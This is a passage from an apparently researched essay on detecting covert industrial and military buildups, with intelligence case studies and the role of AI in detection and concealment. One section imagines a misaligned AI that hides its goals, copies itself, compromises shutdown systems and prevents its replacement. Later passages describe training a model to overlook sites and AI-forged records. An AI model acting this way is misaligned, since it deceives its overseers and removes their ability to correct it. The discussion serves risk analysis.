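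### Whether a boom can keep a secret

The best reply is that a boom involves many people who each know something about it, because a global industry has plants, employees, customers, suppliers and shareholders in many countries. Customers notice when a factory sells less than it should be able to make. A foreign government can enter a plant on its own territory, and the owner can't easily convert that plant to make weapons for use against that country.

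Shareholders are paying close attention to AI spending. The four large technology companies lost nearly $900 billion in market value after their third-quarter results, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report. Amazon, Google and Meta together had spent $45.2 billion more than they took in, compared with a surplus of $36.4 billion a year earlier. Their chief executives would struggle to explain several billion dollars of equipment that earned nothing. This check doesn't apply to state-owned companies, private firms or classified contracts, which a government with a secret programme would probably prefer.

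The reply is also weaker for robots than for data centres, because so much of the robot industry is in China. China installed 59 percent of new industrial robots in 2025 and, if the highest count is right, ships nearly all humanoids. Many of the relevant plants, engineers and customers are therefore under one government, which can tell them to keep quiet.

The number of people who could reveal a buildup would change during the boom. Binder expects that more people may work in factories in the early years, while robots are scarce. Later, an automated economy "would need no defense workers" to build an arsenal. In the earlier calculation, a project that 300 people understood had a 26 percent chance of exposure each year, compared with 2 percent for one that 20 people understood. A government that wants informants in a rival's robot industry should therefore recruit them early, before the jobs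 disappear and while the industry is still small enough to watch.

### When the AI systems themselves are preparing

The cases so far assume that the builder is a government or company whose leaders know what they are planning. But the AI systems that run an automated economy could themselves prepare to seize power without any human knowing. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a misaligned AI, whose goals conflict with those of the people it works for. It hides the conflict, much as Bostrom's AI does in its covert phase. By the time anyone found out, it might have made many copies of itself and compromised the systems for shutting it down.

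In this case, managers and board members at every plant would sincerely believe that their robots were for building houses. Informants and intercepted conversations, normally the best evidence of what a plant is for, would therefore support the civilian explanation. No one would need to convert the plants to make weapons if the same AI already controlled the construction robots, the trucks and the power grid and could use them against people without modification.

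The base-rate calculation would also change if one AI model ran all the plants. A human conspiracy might involve 10 plants in 10,000, and inspectors could look for the odd ones out. With a single model, either all 10,000 would be part of the danger or none would, so comparing them would reveal nothing. Investigators would have to examine the model, for example by testing how it behaves when it believes nobody is watching. If they used copies of the same model to analyse satellite images and purchase records, the two sources would no longer be independent.

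This scenario requires more than a growing economy. Companies currently replace their leading models within months, so an AI that planned to wait ten years would need its successors to share its goals or would have to prevent its own replacement. It would also have to cooperate with other companies' models or overpower them. Governments could make both harder by limiting the share of robots and power stations that any single developer's AI may control. This rule would be easier to enforce than a ban on hidden intentions, because inspectors can check which software a factory runs. It would also limit how much a human conspirator could convert with one command.

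## Surprise despite warning

Governments have often had good evidence of a coming attack but done little because their leaders did not believe it. The third premise, that outsiders read the evidence correctly and believe it, can therefore fail even when satellites, spies and analysts all work well.

*Strategic Warning* (Davis 2003), a paper for the CIA's centre for intelligence analysis, distinguishes two kinds of warning. Tactical warning concerns a specific incident, and at its best it identifies who will strike, when, where and how. Strategic warning concerns a danger that has become more likely or more serious, and is meant to get the government to prepare before anyone knows those details. Analysts can give tactical warning if they see a neighbour loading troops into landing craft, but only strategic warning if they see that it has doubled its fleet of landing craft in three years.

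Until the weapons are ready, nearly all evidence of an industrial buildup is strategic, and it reveals more about a rival's capabilities than its intentions. An older CIA text, also called *Strategic Warning*, cites a 1966 US estimate that intelligence would probably not reveal a Soviet intention to attack until a few hours beforehand, if at all, though signs that Soviet forces were getting ready might come somewhat earlier.

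### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter studied the surprise attack on Pearl Harbor in detail in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962). She called evidence a signal if it pointed to what the enemy was going to do. She called everything else that reached the analysts noise, including reports that were false, ambiguous or about some other danger.

The United States had many warning signs before Japan attacked the American fleet in Hawaii on 7 December 1941. That autumn its codebreakers, who were reading Japan's diplomatic cables, decoded one asking the consulate in Honolulu which ships lay in which part of Pearl Harbor. On 27 November the Navy sent its Pacific commanders an explicit war warning. On the morning of the attack, radar operators in Hawaii saw a large group of aircraft approaching, but the officer on duty assumed they were American bombers due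 from California.

There was also a lot of noise. Other intelligence suggested that Japan might attack Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*. The Navy's war warning listed targets in South-East Asia and did not mention Hawaii. Earlier false alarms had made people less alert, and American planners found it hard to believe that Japan would start a war it could not win. Historians can pick out the cable about Pearl Harbor because they know what happened next, but in 1941 it was one of many, and Tokyo was asking about ships in other ports too.

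Collecting more evidence may not help, because new sources add noise as well as signals. The economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote the foreword to Wohlstetter's book, was more concerned with what people do with the evidence. SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018) quotes his view that people wait until they are certain a crisis has arrived, by which time they have usually missed the chance to act.

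### Why every cure has a cost

The political scientist Richard Betts mostly blames leaders. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), he argues that they often dismiss correct estimates, so better analysis alone would not have prevented the worst failures. He also thinks such failures are inevitable, because each of the usual reforms creates a new problem.

| Reform | What it should fix | What it causes |
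|---|---|---|
| Always report the worst case | Analysts who play down a threat | Frequent alarms that leaders learn to ignore, and costly preparations that may provoke the rival |
| Produce more analysis | Overlooked evidence | More reports than leaders have time to read |
| Give leaders competing views | An agency with one fixed opinion | Non-experts have to choose between experts, and wrong arguments get as much support as right ones |
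| Appoint a devil's advocate, whose job is to argue against the majority | Agreement that nobody questions | Colleagues who discount the objections because somebody is paid to make them |

As a junior member of the National Security Council staff, Betts never had time to read all the analyses relevant to his work.

Betts found further support in the October 1973 war, when Egypt and Syria surprised Israel. The historian Avi Shlaim later collected proposals for reforming Israeli intelligence, including a special adviser to the prime minister and a central unit for evaluating evidence. Betts pointed out that the United States already had its own version of each, yet its agencies had misjudged the same war.

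Studying earlier failures doesn't seem to be enough either. Donald Rumsfeld was defense secretary during the terrorist attacks of 11 September 2001, and he had often recommended Wohlstetter's book before then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Roberta Wohlstetter, 94; wrote Pearl Harbor study*. Reform could still be useful, since a government could halve the number of surprises and suffer some anyway.

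### Stalin and the German buildup

Germany's invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 (Operation Barbarossa) is the surprise attack most like an industrial buildup, because the preparations were enormous and took months. Hitler ordered them in December 1940, and a Soviet source in Berlin reported the decision within two weeks. About three million German soldiers then gathered near the border.

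Many more warnings followed. In an account for the History channel's website, Greenspan writes that railway workers saw huge numbers of soldiers moving east and that captured saboteurs talked about an attack. In the last ten days before the attack, Soviet intelligence officers reportedly gave the right or nearly right date at least 47 times.

Stalin had reasons to doubt the warnings. They gave many different dates, as the historian Kirill Anderson notes in *Stalin ignores warnings of invasion*, and some had already passed. The source in Berlin had expected war in March. Britain also warned him, but it badly wanted the Soviet Union in the war. Stalin felt certain that Hitler would deal with Britain first, and the Germans encouraged this belief with a deception campaign that Hitler partly directed, according to the CIA's review of *What Stalin Knew*. Stalin was also so afraid of provoking Germany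 that he let its reconnaissance planes fly deep into Soviet territory.

Germany could not hide three million soldiers, so it spread a false explanation for them. According to Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, the story was that the troops were there to force concessions from Stalin. Many Soviet reports therefore predicted blackmail as well as war, and Stalin waited for an ultimatum that never came. He was right that much of his intelligence was disinformation, but he could not tell which reports were false.

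### Israel in 1973

Israel's intelligence was better than Stalin's. Shlaim (1976), in *Failures in National Intelligence Estimates*, describes Israel's information about Egyptian and Syrian movements as ample and accurate, and asks why Israel still misjudged what the two countries intended.

Israel was surprised partly because its military intelligence relied on a theory that had once been right. Analysts believed that Egypt would not go to war until it had long-range aircraft to attack Israel's air force and Scud missiles to deter strikes deep inside Egypt. But the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat, had decided to fight with the weapons he had. The official inquiry blamed the analysts' "persistent adherence" to their theory, according to The Wilson Quarterly (2014).

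Ashraf Marwan, a close adviser to Sadat who was spying for Israel, reported this change. The Forward's *In the trenches panic and disillusionment* cites the historian Uri Bar-Joseph as saying that the head of military intelligence, Eli Zeira, did not pass the report on. Zeira later claimed that Marwan was a double agent, but most intelligence officers reject that. When aerial photographs showed a massive Egyptian deployment, Zeira still considered war unlikely. On the other front, Syria had eight times as many tanks as Israel.

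By then, five of the six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria in Zeira's research division thought war was certain or highly likely, but Israel's leaders didn't know that. The document they received listed many warning signs, then concluded that the probability of war was low. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* makes a related point about the United States, where a warning passes through people in several roles, any of whom may misjudge it, before it reaches anyone who can act on it.

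The CIA made the same mistake with less at stake. Its analysts thought the Arab armies were too weak to attack and never explored whether Arab leaders might risk defeat for a political goal (CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War*). An intern at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, concluded in September that war was imminent, but the agency was not allowed to issue finished assessments. She briefed the CIA on 4 October, two days before the attack, but the CIA was sceptical (Jewish Virtual Library's *NSA Review Of Intelligence Failures In The Yom Kippur War*).

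### Israel in 2023

Fifty years later, Israel had Hamas's plan before the group invaded from Gaza on 7 October 2023, killing about 1,200 people. In *Israel knew Hamas’ attack plan more than a year ago*, the journalists Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman report that Israeli officials had obtained a document of about 40 pages, which they code-named "Jericho Wall", that set out such an invasion point by point. Military and intelligence officials thought the plan was aspirational and too difficult for Hamas to carry out.

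Ynet's *'Jericho Wall'* describes later testimony that Israel had discovered the core of Hamas's attack plan in 2018. Only two or three fairly junior officers insisted that Hamas could carry it out. The army's southern command had prepared for at most a few dozen attackers entering at six to eight points, but Hamas planned a much larger attack. Some senior officers who reviewed the plan in the year before the attack did not know about the 2018 discovery, so they could not tell how long Hamas had been working on it.

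In July 2023 an experienced analyst warned that a Hamas training exercise followed "a plan designed to start a war", according to i24NEWS's *Israel dismissed intel about Hamas attack plan over a year ago*. IDA, an American defence research institute, found that border sentries also raised the alarm several times and that their superiors ignored them.

Disbelief was easier because it suited Israel's Gaza policy, which relied on the idea that money and work permits would keep Hamas quiet. *Bringing Politics Back In* (2024) argues that leaders' political priorities strengthened the prevailing theory when it matched them, and overrode estimates that war was likely when it did not. On this view, no technical or organisational reform can remove the political causes of surprise.

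### Ukraine, where the warning was right

American and British intelligence services correctly predicted Russia's invasion of Ukraine. At the end of October 2021, the CIA and MI6 sent Kyiv formal memos predicting a large attack from several directions early in 2022 (NDTV's *Invasion They Saw Coming*). Britain checked the assessment independently, and Washington also shared a great deal of information with France, Germany and the European Union (Stars and Stripes, *Intelligence community made right call on Russia invasion*, 2022). On 18 February President Biden said publicly that Russia would invade within the week (The Intercept, 2022), and it did on 24 February.

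President Zelenskyy and most European governments had doubted the warnings, according to The Guardian's *A war foretold* (2026), which draws on more than 100 interviews. Nobody doubted that Russian troops were there, because anyone could see them in commercial satellite images. The dispute was over whether Russia was preparing for war or applying diplomatic pressure (RUSI, *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*), the same question Stalin had answered wrongly.

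People who doubted the warnings had several reasons. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn some of them. French military intelligence thought Russia would lose too much by conquering Ukraine, which resembles the CIA's reasoning in 1973. People also remembered Iraq, where the United States had gone to war over weapons that did not exist, and where the aluminium tubes had played a part. *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (Abdalla, Davies and colleagues, 2022) traces much of the distrust of intelligence services to that episode. Zelenskyy also worried that public alarm would damage Ukraine's economy.

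The Biden administration published Russia's invasion plans, hoping to deter the attack or at least disrupt it, as Jones (2026) recounts in *Out of the Shadows*. This didn't deter Russia, but it countered Russian disinformation and helped unite Ukraine's allies. Ikani argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warnings can succeed to different degrees. In this case, American officials were right about the invasion but wrong to fear that Kyiv would fall within days.

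The 36-month example allowed four months for outsiders to believe their evidence. Kyiv had almost that long between the memos and the invasion, Stalin had about six months after the first report from Berlin, and Israel had Jericho Wall for more than a year. If outsiders in the example took 12 months to believe, the margin would fall from 3 months to −5. The real delay may be shorter than 12 months, because these cases are famous for how long the doubts lasted.

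### What false alarms do to belief

Betts repeats a story about an official who worked at the British Foreign Office from 1903 to 1950. Every year, colleagues came to him predicting war, and every year he denied it. He was wrong only twice, about the two world wars, which is a success rate of about 96 percent.

Leaders who never want to miss an attack have to act on weak evidence, and most of their alarms will be false, for the same reason that most flagged factories in the earlier example were innocent. Leaders who wait for strong evidence have fewer false alarms but are surprised more often. Which is better depends on how much harm a response does compared with a surprise attack. If a response does a tenth as much harm as a successful surprise attack and reliably prevents one, it is worth responding whenever the chance of an attack is above 10 percent.

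False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning. Suppose a minister thinks her warning service is equally likely to be good, with half its alarms real, or poor, with one in twenty real. Each false alarm gives her more reason to think the service is poor.

| False alarms so far | Chance that the next alarm is real |
|---|---|
| None | 28 percent |
| One | 21 percent |
| Two | 15 percent |
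| Three | 11 percent |
| Four | 8 percent |

With a 10 percent threshold, the minister stops responding after the fourth false alarm. But a good service will, by chance, start with four false alarms one time in sixteen, so she may ignore a service that works even though she is reasoning correctly.

In May 1973, Israel's chief of staff, David Elazar, and his colleagues thought an attack more likely than they later did in October, and Israel prepared for a war that did not come. According to a note in Betts's article, Elazar complained that after this mistake he could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers. An enemy can exploit this loss of credibility by mobilising and standing down several times. Even a correct warning can look like a mistake, because an attacker who loses the advantage of surprise may cancel the attack.

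Tornado forecasters have much more data than ministers do. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports 2009 research that found tornadoes kill and injure more people where false alarms are more common. After a tornado devastated Joplin, Missouri, in 2011, the National Weather Service concluded that frequent sirens had made many residents complacent.

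*False Alarms and Near Misses* (2023) recommends that forecasters state the uncertainty in every warning and explain why an alarm turned out to be false. Intelligence agencies could do the same. A minister who hears five separate warnings, each of an event with a 20 percent chance, should expect about four of the events not to happen. The analyst still has to decide whether to alert her now or wait for better evidence. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models this choice using Pearl Harbor.

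### Precise warnings and willing leaders

Erik Dahl is more optimistic than Betts. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, he compares failures with cases in which intelligence prevented or blunted an attack. He finds that success depends less on imagination or better analysis than on precise tactical intelligence and leaders who will listen to it.

One of his successes came six months after Pearl Harbor. American codebreakers suspected that Japan's next target was Midway, a small island base in the Pacific. To check, they had the base report in an uncoded radio message that its water plant had broken down. Japanese messages soon mentioned that the target was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz trusted his intelligence officers and had his carriers waiting, and American aircraft sank four Japanese carriers.

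Dahl's two conditions account for the other cases fairly well. Stalin had precise dates, some of them wrong, but was not willing to listen. Washington and Kyiv had similar warnings in 2022 and reacted very differently. However, willingness to listen is much easier to judge afterwards than beforehand.

Precise warning would be harder to get for a buildup than for an attack. Instead of the date and place of an attack, governments would need to know when the weapons will be ready and what they are for, and the builder may not decide their purpose until late. Waiting for precise intelligence would use up most of the warning time, so Davis wants governments to start preparing on strategic warning alone. But he also finds that before 11 September 2001 officials received strategic warning of a major terrorist attack, believed it, and still did not do enough.

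### Would a slow buildup be easier to believe?

A slow buildup gives doubters time to change their minds. In October 1973 Israel's leaders had a few days to interpret the Egyptian deployment, whereas officials watching a three-year construction programme could return to the same question every month. They could also test their theories. If a motor plant is meant for military drones, orders for explosives should rise before it reaches full production, and analysts can record that prediction and check it. A builder would have to keep its cover story consistent for years.

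More observers could also help, because one stubborn leader cannot stop other governments from reaching their own conclusions. Zeira could keep Marwan's report from his superiors, but no official could do that with commercial satellite images. Extra observers help less if they all rely on the same images, since they may all make the same mistake.

Nobody has ever seen a robot economy turn into an overwhelming military force. The Israeli army compared Hamas's attack plan, Jericho Wall, with the worst attack it had imagined and judged the plan unrealistic. A prediction about AI-driven industry would seem even stranger. Davis cites a 1998 commission chaired by Donald Rumsfeld that urged officials to check that analysts were not dismissing dangers merely because there was no clear precedent. Officials who followed that advice would also take more false alarms seriously.

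Hostile intent would also be harder to establish. Stalin, Israel's leaders and European governments all knew there was an army at the border and still misread its purpose. Factories have many more innocent explanations than armies, and the country that owns them might be an ally or a major trading partner. Its leaders may not have decided to use them against anyone, in which case there would be no plan like Jericho Wall for a spy to steal.

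Many people would also gain from ignoring signs of a buildup. In 1972 American officials welcomed a large buyer of wheat and did not want clear warnings about it, and in 1979 the United States needed Pakistan's help too much to punish its nuclear programme. A robot boom would offer far larger rewards to suppliers, investors and the governments that tax them. They would receive those rewards every year, but the harm from being wrong might not appear until the end of the buildup.

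A false alarm would also take longer to expose. An analyst who predicts an attack on Friday loses credibility by Monday if none comes, but one who predicts military dominance in four years may have to wait four years to be proved right or wrong. She avoids Elazar's problem, but she can't build a record of success, and many of the officials who heard her will have moved on. The officers who reviewed Jericho Wall without knowing about 2018 had lost five years of evidence in this way. A dated list of what the agency expected to see each year and what it saw would let a new minister judge whether the case for alarm had grown stronger.

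## Detection and concealment when both sides use AI

AI could help analysts find signs of a buildup that they would otherwise miss because they have too much to read. But the leader would have better AI, and could use it to plan a buildup that leaves fewer traces. The detection and recognition lags could get shorter or longer, depending on which effect is larger.

Intelligence agencies already use software for several parts of this work. Some programs compare satellite images of one place on different dates and mark what has changed. Others match customs entries with company registers to find buyers that share a director. Translation programs let analysts search documents in languages they can't read. The software then ranks its findings, and analysts start with the most likely leads.

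### A search for missile sites in China

*Rapid broad area search and detection of Chinese surface-to-air missile sites* (Marcum, Davis and colleagues, 2017) reports an unusually well-documented test of automated search. The researchers asked people to search about 90,000 square kilometres of south-eastern China for anti-aircraft missile sites. The area contained 16, including two the researchers hadn't known about.

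Three analysts with some experience took 60 hours on average to search the images by eye. For the second search, the researchers trained a neural network on 94 Chinese sites outside the search area, and it produced a ranked list of about 2,100 places to check. Four people who had never analysed satellite images went through the list in 42 minutes on average. Both groups scored about 90 percent on a measure that penalises missed sites and false finds. After a correction for a small difference in area, the assisted search was 81 times faster.

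At these rates, one analyst would need about three working years to search all of China by eye, but two weeks to check the network's suggestions. A government could repeat the network-assisted search every few months.

The figure of 81 includes only the time people spent looking. The network also needed about 13 hours to process the images, after 23 hours of preparation and training. Fewer than one in a hundred of the places it suggested were real missile sites. The wrong suggestions added little work, because a missile site has a distinctive ring of launch pads and reviewers could reject a wrong one in little more than a second. Reviewers could not rule out a suspected secret weapons plant that quickly by looking at its roof.

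The network flagged a new site with a layout unlike any in its training data, so it could cope with some variety. But all the reviewers missed one site because a later step in the software had discarded it. The network had identified that site with 99.999 percent confidence, but no neighbouring image had also triggered a detection. Analysts searching by eye tend to make different mistakes from one another, while a fault in a shared filter affects everyone who uses it.

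### What the agencies report

Figures from intelligence agencies are less precise, and they come from officials who are asking for money. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images for the US government, told Congress in March 2026 that automated tools do "about 30 percent of basic analytic work". In the same statement, *Testimony of Mr. Brett Markham* (2026), its deputy director said that military commands using Maven, the agency's image-recognition system, had cut the time they need to detect an object by as much as 80 percent "in some cases". Maven has more than 30,000 users. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that an earlier claim, that one unit had gone from hours to minutes, came from an exercise.

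Most of these gains concern known objects, such as vehicles and launchers, that commanders want to find quickly so they can hit them. Detecting a buildup requires noticing something nobody has seen before. Frank Whitworth, then head of the NGA, said in 2025 that he wanted the software to spot "anomalies" as well as known objects, according to Defense One's *AI is helping the Pentagon go from finding targets to predicting threats* (2025). Success at spotting anomalies is much harder to measure, because nobody can count the ones the software missed.

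Other agencies have also adopted AI. The National Security Agency uses it to identify speakers and translate more than 90 languages, and the CIA has a chatbot that summarises public sources, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It*. In April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had recently produced its first intelligence report written by AI. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) adds that Britain's MI6 was already using AI in 2024. In September 2026 the National Security Agency's cybersecurity chief predicted that work taking days or weeks will become "much faster" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*).

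The NGA also expects its data to more than triple by fiscal year 2032, according to its director's statement to Congress (Bredenkamp, 2026, *Testimony of Lt. Gen Michele H. Bredenkamp*). If tools do 30 percent of the work, the same staff can handle only about 1.4 times as much material. If the work grows in step with the data, the tools will have to do about two thirds of it to keep the backlog from growing. Limited computing capacity can also slow the tools. In Breaking Defense's *‘Success begets challenges’*, Whitworth complained that Maven was slowing down because it produced far more detections on the same computing capacity it had in 2017.

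### Where the delay moves

The 14-month detection lag in the 36-month example could consist of 5 months for the builder to put up anything recognisable, 3 more before a satellite takes a good picture of it, and another 6 before an analyst notices what the picture shows. If AI cut the last step to a week, the detection lag would fall to about 8 months and the margin would rise from 3 months to almost 9. Even instant analysis would not shorten the first two steps.

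The second step depends on where governments point their satellites. A search for unknown factories has to compete with wartime commanders' requests for pictures of the front. *Testimony of VADM Frank D Whitworth* describes assigning satellites as a difficult balance between priorities, needs and deadlines, and reports that the NGA now uses AI to help. Software can use each satellite's spare time more efficiently and point a sharper camera at whatever a cheaper one has flagged.

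The next delay is in checking the lead. Communications of the ACM notes that image searches usually produce more likely locations than people on the ground can visit, even for problems such as poaching. A government can seldom send anyone to a suspicious plant in a rival country. It can instead ask an agent, wait for a supplier's records or photograph deliveries for several months. If AI finds ten times as many suspicious plants, each agent has ten times as many to check.

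Agencies also need time to approve what they have found. The Cipher Brief describes analysts who get a match from the software in seconds and then wait hours or days for other agencies to agree. This delay is a serious problem in a crisis but not in a three-year buildup. Convincing a minister takes longer. Ellis said that AI will help CIA analysts draft their main judgments and check them against the agency's standards, but "won't do the thinking" for them (Defense One, 2026). Analysts are still working out how much confidence to put in a machine's finding and how to cite it. A minister would probably trust an analyst she has known for years over a machine's ranking that she can't question.

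AI could shorten the recognition lag by rechecking old evidence as new reports arrive. A program could have compared the early photographs of Dimona with every later report. But a model trained on analysts' reports can also repeat their assumptions. MeriTalk's *NGA Expands Maven AI System in Year of AI, Whitworth Says* (2025) reports that the NGA had begun training commercial models on its own past reports. A model trained this way in 1960 would have learned from the analysts who discounted the rumours about Dimona.

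### How a leader could use AI to hide

A builder's AI could make a buildup harder to detect without any new weapon. It could spread orders over enough suppliers that none of them sees an unusual one, and move goods when traffic is already heavy. It could also check the builder's own sites in the same commercial images a rival would use, and correct whatever gave them away. Human planners can do all this, but they make mistakes and sometimes leak plans.

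Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), writing for OpenAI in *AI and International Security*, add that a side that plans further ahead can set traps the other side cannot see. A move may look attractive to the weaker side because the harm comes more steps ahead than that side can work through. In a buildup, the trap might be a suspicious site that the builder wants its rivals to watch.

AI could also find designs that need less industrial plant, as engineers did without AI when they replaced gaseous diffusion with centrifuges. Pruet and colleagues worry that AI might make important discoveries inside a data centre, with almost nothing visible from outside. That would remove some of the warning signs governments rely on, though Pruet and colleagues expect new ones to appear. They also ask whether AI will shorten the life of secrets, since a good enough model could work out a rival's plans or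 rediscover its technology without stealing anything. They think AI could create new secrets while exposing old ones.

False documents are probably the easiest part to automate. Smugglers have long falsified paperwork, as they did for the cargo of the BBC China. A cover story usually fails when one record contradicts another. If a story depends on 20 records, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of contradicting something an investigator can check, the story survives about 12 percent of the time. If AI reduces that chance to 1 percent, the story survives about 82 percent of the time. It is harder to make the story match records held by foreign suppliers and customs offices, because the builder would have to alter those too.

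Forged satellite images mainly threaten people who don't own satellites. To deceive a government that has its own, a forger would have to break into the system that receives the pictures. Journalists, small states and voters rely on published images, and anyone can publish a false one. A builder could invent evidence of a buildup in a rival country, or flood the public with fake sightings of its own sites until people stopped paying attention. It could also dismiss a genuine picture as fake. Nobody disputed the pictures of Russian troops near Ukraine in 2022, but if pictures are in doubt, governments will have to establish whether they are real before they can discuss what a rival intends. Images from several companies would help, because a forger would have to alter all of them consistently.

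### The Relative Advantage Index

Allison and Herzog (2025) built a model of this race for secret nuclear programmes, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*. They give the ability to hide a programme a score P and the ability to detect one a score D. The Relative Advantage Index (RAI) is the difference between them:

RAI = P − D

Allison and Herzog set P at 20 and D at 50 today, so the index starts at −30, which favours the inspectors. Technology for hiding then improves along an S-shaped curve towards a ceiling of 120, because companies keep improving general-purpose AI whatever its effect on weapons. They assume detection improves in jumps because, historically, governments made their largest improvements after a shock, such as the discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991.

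The chance of detecting a programme depends on the index:

chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI))

At −30, detection is almost certain. At zero the chance is 55 percent, at +10 it is 12 percent, and it never falls below 10. (An earlier version of the formula in the paper has a sign reversed, which would make better hiding easier to detect. The version above fits the text and roughly reproduces the published results.)

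Finally, they assume that states make 0.05 secret attempts a year, or one every 20 years. In their fastest scenario, hiding overtakes detection after about 13 months, and from then on 90 percent of attempts go undetected. Over the remaining 8.9 years of a decade, that gives 0.05 × 0.9 × 8.9, or about 0.4 undetected attempts, and a 33 percent chance of at least one. The table shows that chance for each scenario.

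| Assumed progress in hiding | Nominal doubling time | Small detection upgrades in years 3 and 7 | Large upgrades in years 1, 3 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | 16 percent | Under 1 percent |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | 23 percent | 12 percent |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | 33 percent | 32 percent |
| Transformative AI, with more attempts once hiding is easy | 7 months | 76 percent | 59 percent |

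Large early upgrades to detection almost eliminate the risk if AI progress is slow, but in the fastest scenario hiding still overtakes detection, only about four months later than it otherwise would. Allison and Herzog conclude that governments would then have to control the technology itself or reduce states' reasons for wanting a bomb.

The index is presented as a way to organise the analysis, not as a prediction. Its scores, such as a P of 20 or a D of 50, have no units, and nobody has measured them. The rate of attempts assumes that about ten capable states each have a 0.5 percent chance of starting a secret programme in any year. This rate is checked against the programmes discovered since 1991, which cannot show how many went undiscovered. In the fastest scenario these assumptions nearly determine the answer, because ten years of attempts at that rate, with 90 percent of them unseen,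 would produce at most 0.45 undetected programmes on average.

The paper's sensitivity tests are also inconsistent. Allison and Herzog write in one place that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent halves the risk in the fastest scenarios. But by their formula, the share of programmes that escape detection would fall only from 90 to 85 percent, which cuts the risk by about 6 percent.

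The model also leaves out when a buildup is discovered, which matters more than whether it is ever discovered. It gives each attempt a single chance of discovery, but a real programme runs for years. If outsiders had a 10 percent chance of finding a programme each year, they would find 41 percent of five-year programmes before the end. Some of those discoveries would still come too late to be useful.

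### Many watchers with weaker tools

Allison and Herzog mostly consider states that would use commercial AI to catch up with the nuclear powers. A leader in AI would have better tools than the people watching it, so its ability to hide a project might grow faster than their ability to find it. The watchers' main advantage is that there are many of them. If ten independent watchers each have a 10 percent chance of noticing a project in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 65 percent. With twenty watchers who each have a 5 percent chance, it is 64 percent. These figures hold only if the watchers don't all rely on the same images.

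Watchers can also rely on evidence that is expensive to fake. A builder can write a false permit for almost nothing, but a site with 100,000 chips still has to get rid of 160 MW of heat. The builder could put up empty buildings with cooling towers to waste analysts' time, but thermal images would show that they were cold. Ten decoys that gave off as much heat as the real site would use 1,600 MW in total, more than the computing equipment at any site Epoch AI tracks. Better AI doesn't change these quantities, so watchers should spend more on measuring heat, power and bulk deliveries, and trust documents less.

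The watchers' advantage shrinks if the leader finds a design that needs much less power or material, because the watchers would then be measuring the wrong things. The leader's AI would probably also be far better at inventing unfamiliar industrial plants than the watchers' AI would be at working out what those plants do.

Watchers might try to close the gap by buying the leader's AI to analyse their images, but a builder that controlled the model could train it to overlook the builder's sites, and the watchers might never find out. For a first search, a weaker model of their own would be safer and probably good enough. The network that found the Chinese missile sites learned from 94 examples and ran on graphics cards that anyone could buy in 2017.

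## The time governments take to decide and act

A government that believes a warning still has to agree on a response and make it work. The fourth premise is that outsiders can do both in the time left. The 36-month example allowed six months for deciding and nine for acting, but real cases have taken from twelve days to more than a decade.

Decision time runs from the day leaders accept the evidence to the day they choose a response, and action time runs from then until the response works.

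### Cuba in 1962 and Syria in 2007

An American U-2 photographed Soviet missile sites in Cuba on 14 October 1962. Analysts recognised them the next day, and President Kennedy saw the pictures on the morning of 16 October. He and his advisers debated air strikes, an invasion and a naval blockade. By 21 October, five days after seeing the pictures, he had chosen the blockade, which began three days later. On 28 October, seven days after Kennedy's decision, the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and secretly to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

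The United States had done much of the work before it found the missiles. Kennedy had said publicly in September that he would not accept offensive missiles in Cuba, so his advisers did not have to debate whether they mattered. The armed forces had plans for a blockade, an air campaign and an invasion, and many of the ships were already heading to the Caribbean for an exercise. Even so, American analysts thought the medium-range missiles were ready to fire by the time Khrushchev gave way. The blockade succeeded because Khrushchev did not want a war, and a more determined opponent could have kept the missiles in Cuba.

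Outsiders had much more time to respond to Syria's secret reactor. Work began in 2001, and the first evidence reached foreign intelligence services in 2005, but Israel obtained photographs from inside the building only in March 2007. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert asked President Bush to bomb it. Bush refused in July because his intelligence agencies had low confidence that the reactor was part of a weapons programme, and suggested diplomacy instead. Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor on the night of 5 September, about six months after Israel got the photographs.

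Israel had only one building to hit, and it stood above ground. A small group of ministers made the decision, and they had to act before the reactor started running, because bombing it after that could have contaminated the Euphrates. Israel also kept quiet about the strike, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Bush's diplomatic route would have been far slower. The IAEA did not conclude that the building was very likely a reactor until May 2011, more than three years after Israel destroyed it.

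### Britain, Iran and the pandemic

In February 1934 a committee of British officials and military chiefs identified Germany as the "ultimate potential enemy" and proposed closing the worst gaps in Britain's defences within five years. Ministers cut the army's share and put more into the air force. The Treasury worried that heavy borrowing would weaken the economy Britain would need in a long war, and until March 1938 the government tried to keep rearmament from disrupting ordinary trade. The air force ordered its first Hurricanes and Spitfires in June 1936 and received Hurricanes in December 1937, almost four years after the committee's report. The fighters arrived in time to defend Britain in 1940 but too late to stop Germany from taking Austria or Czechoslovakia.

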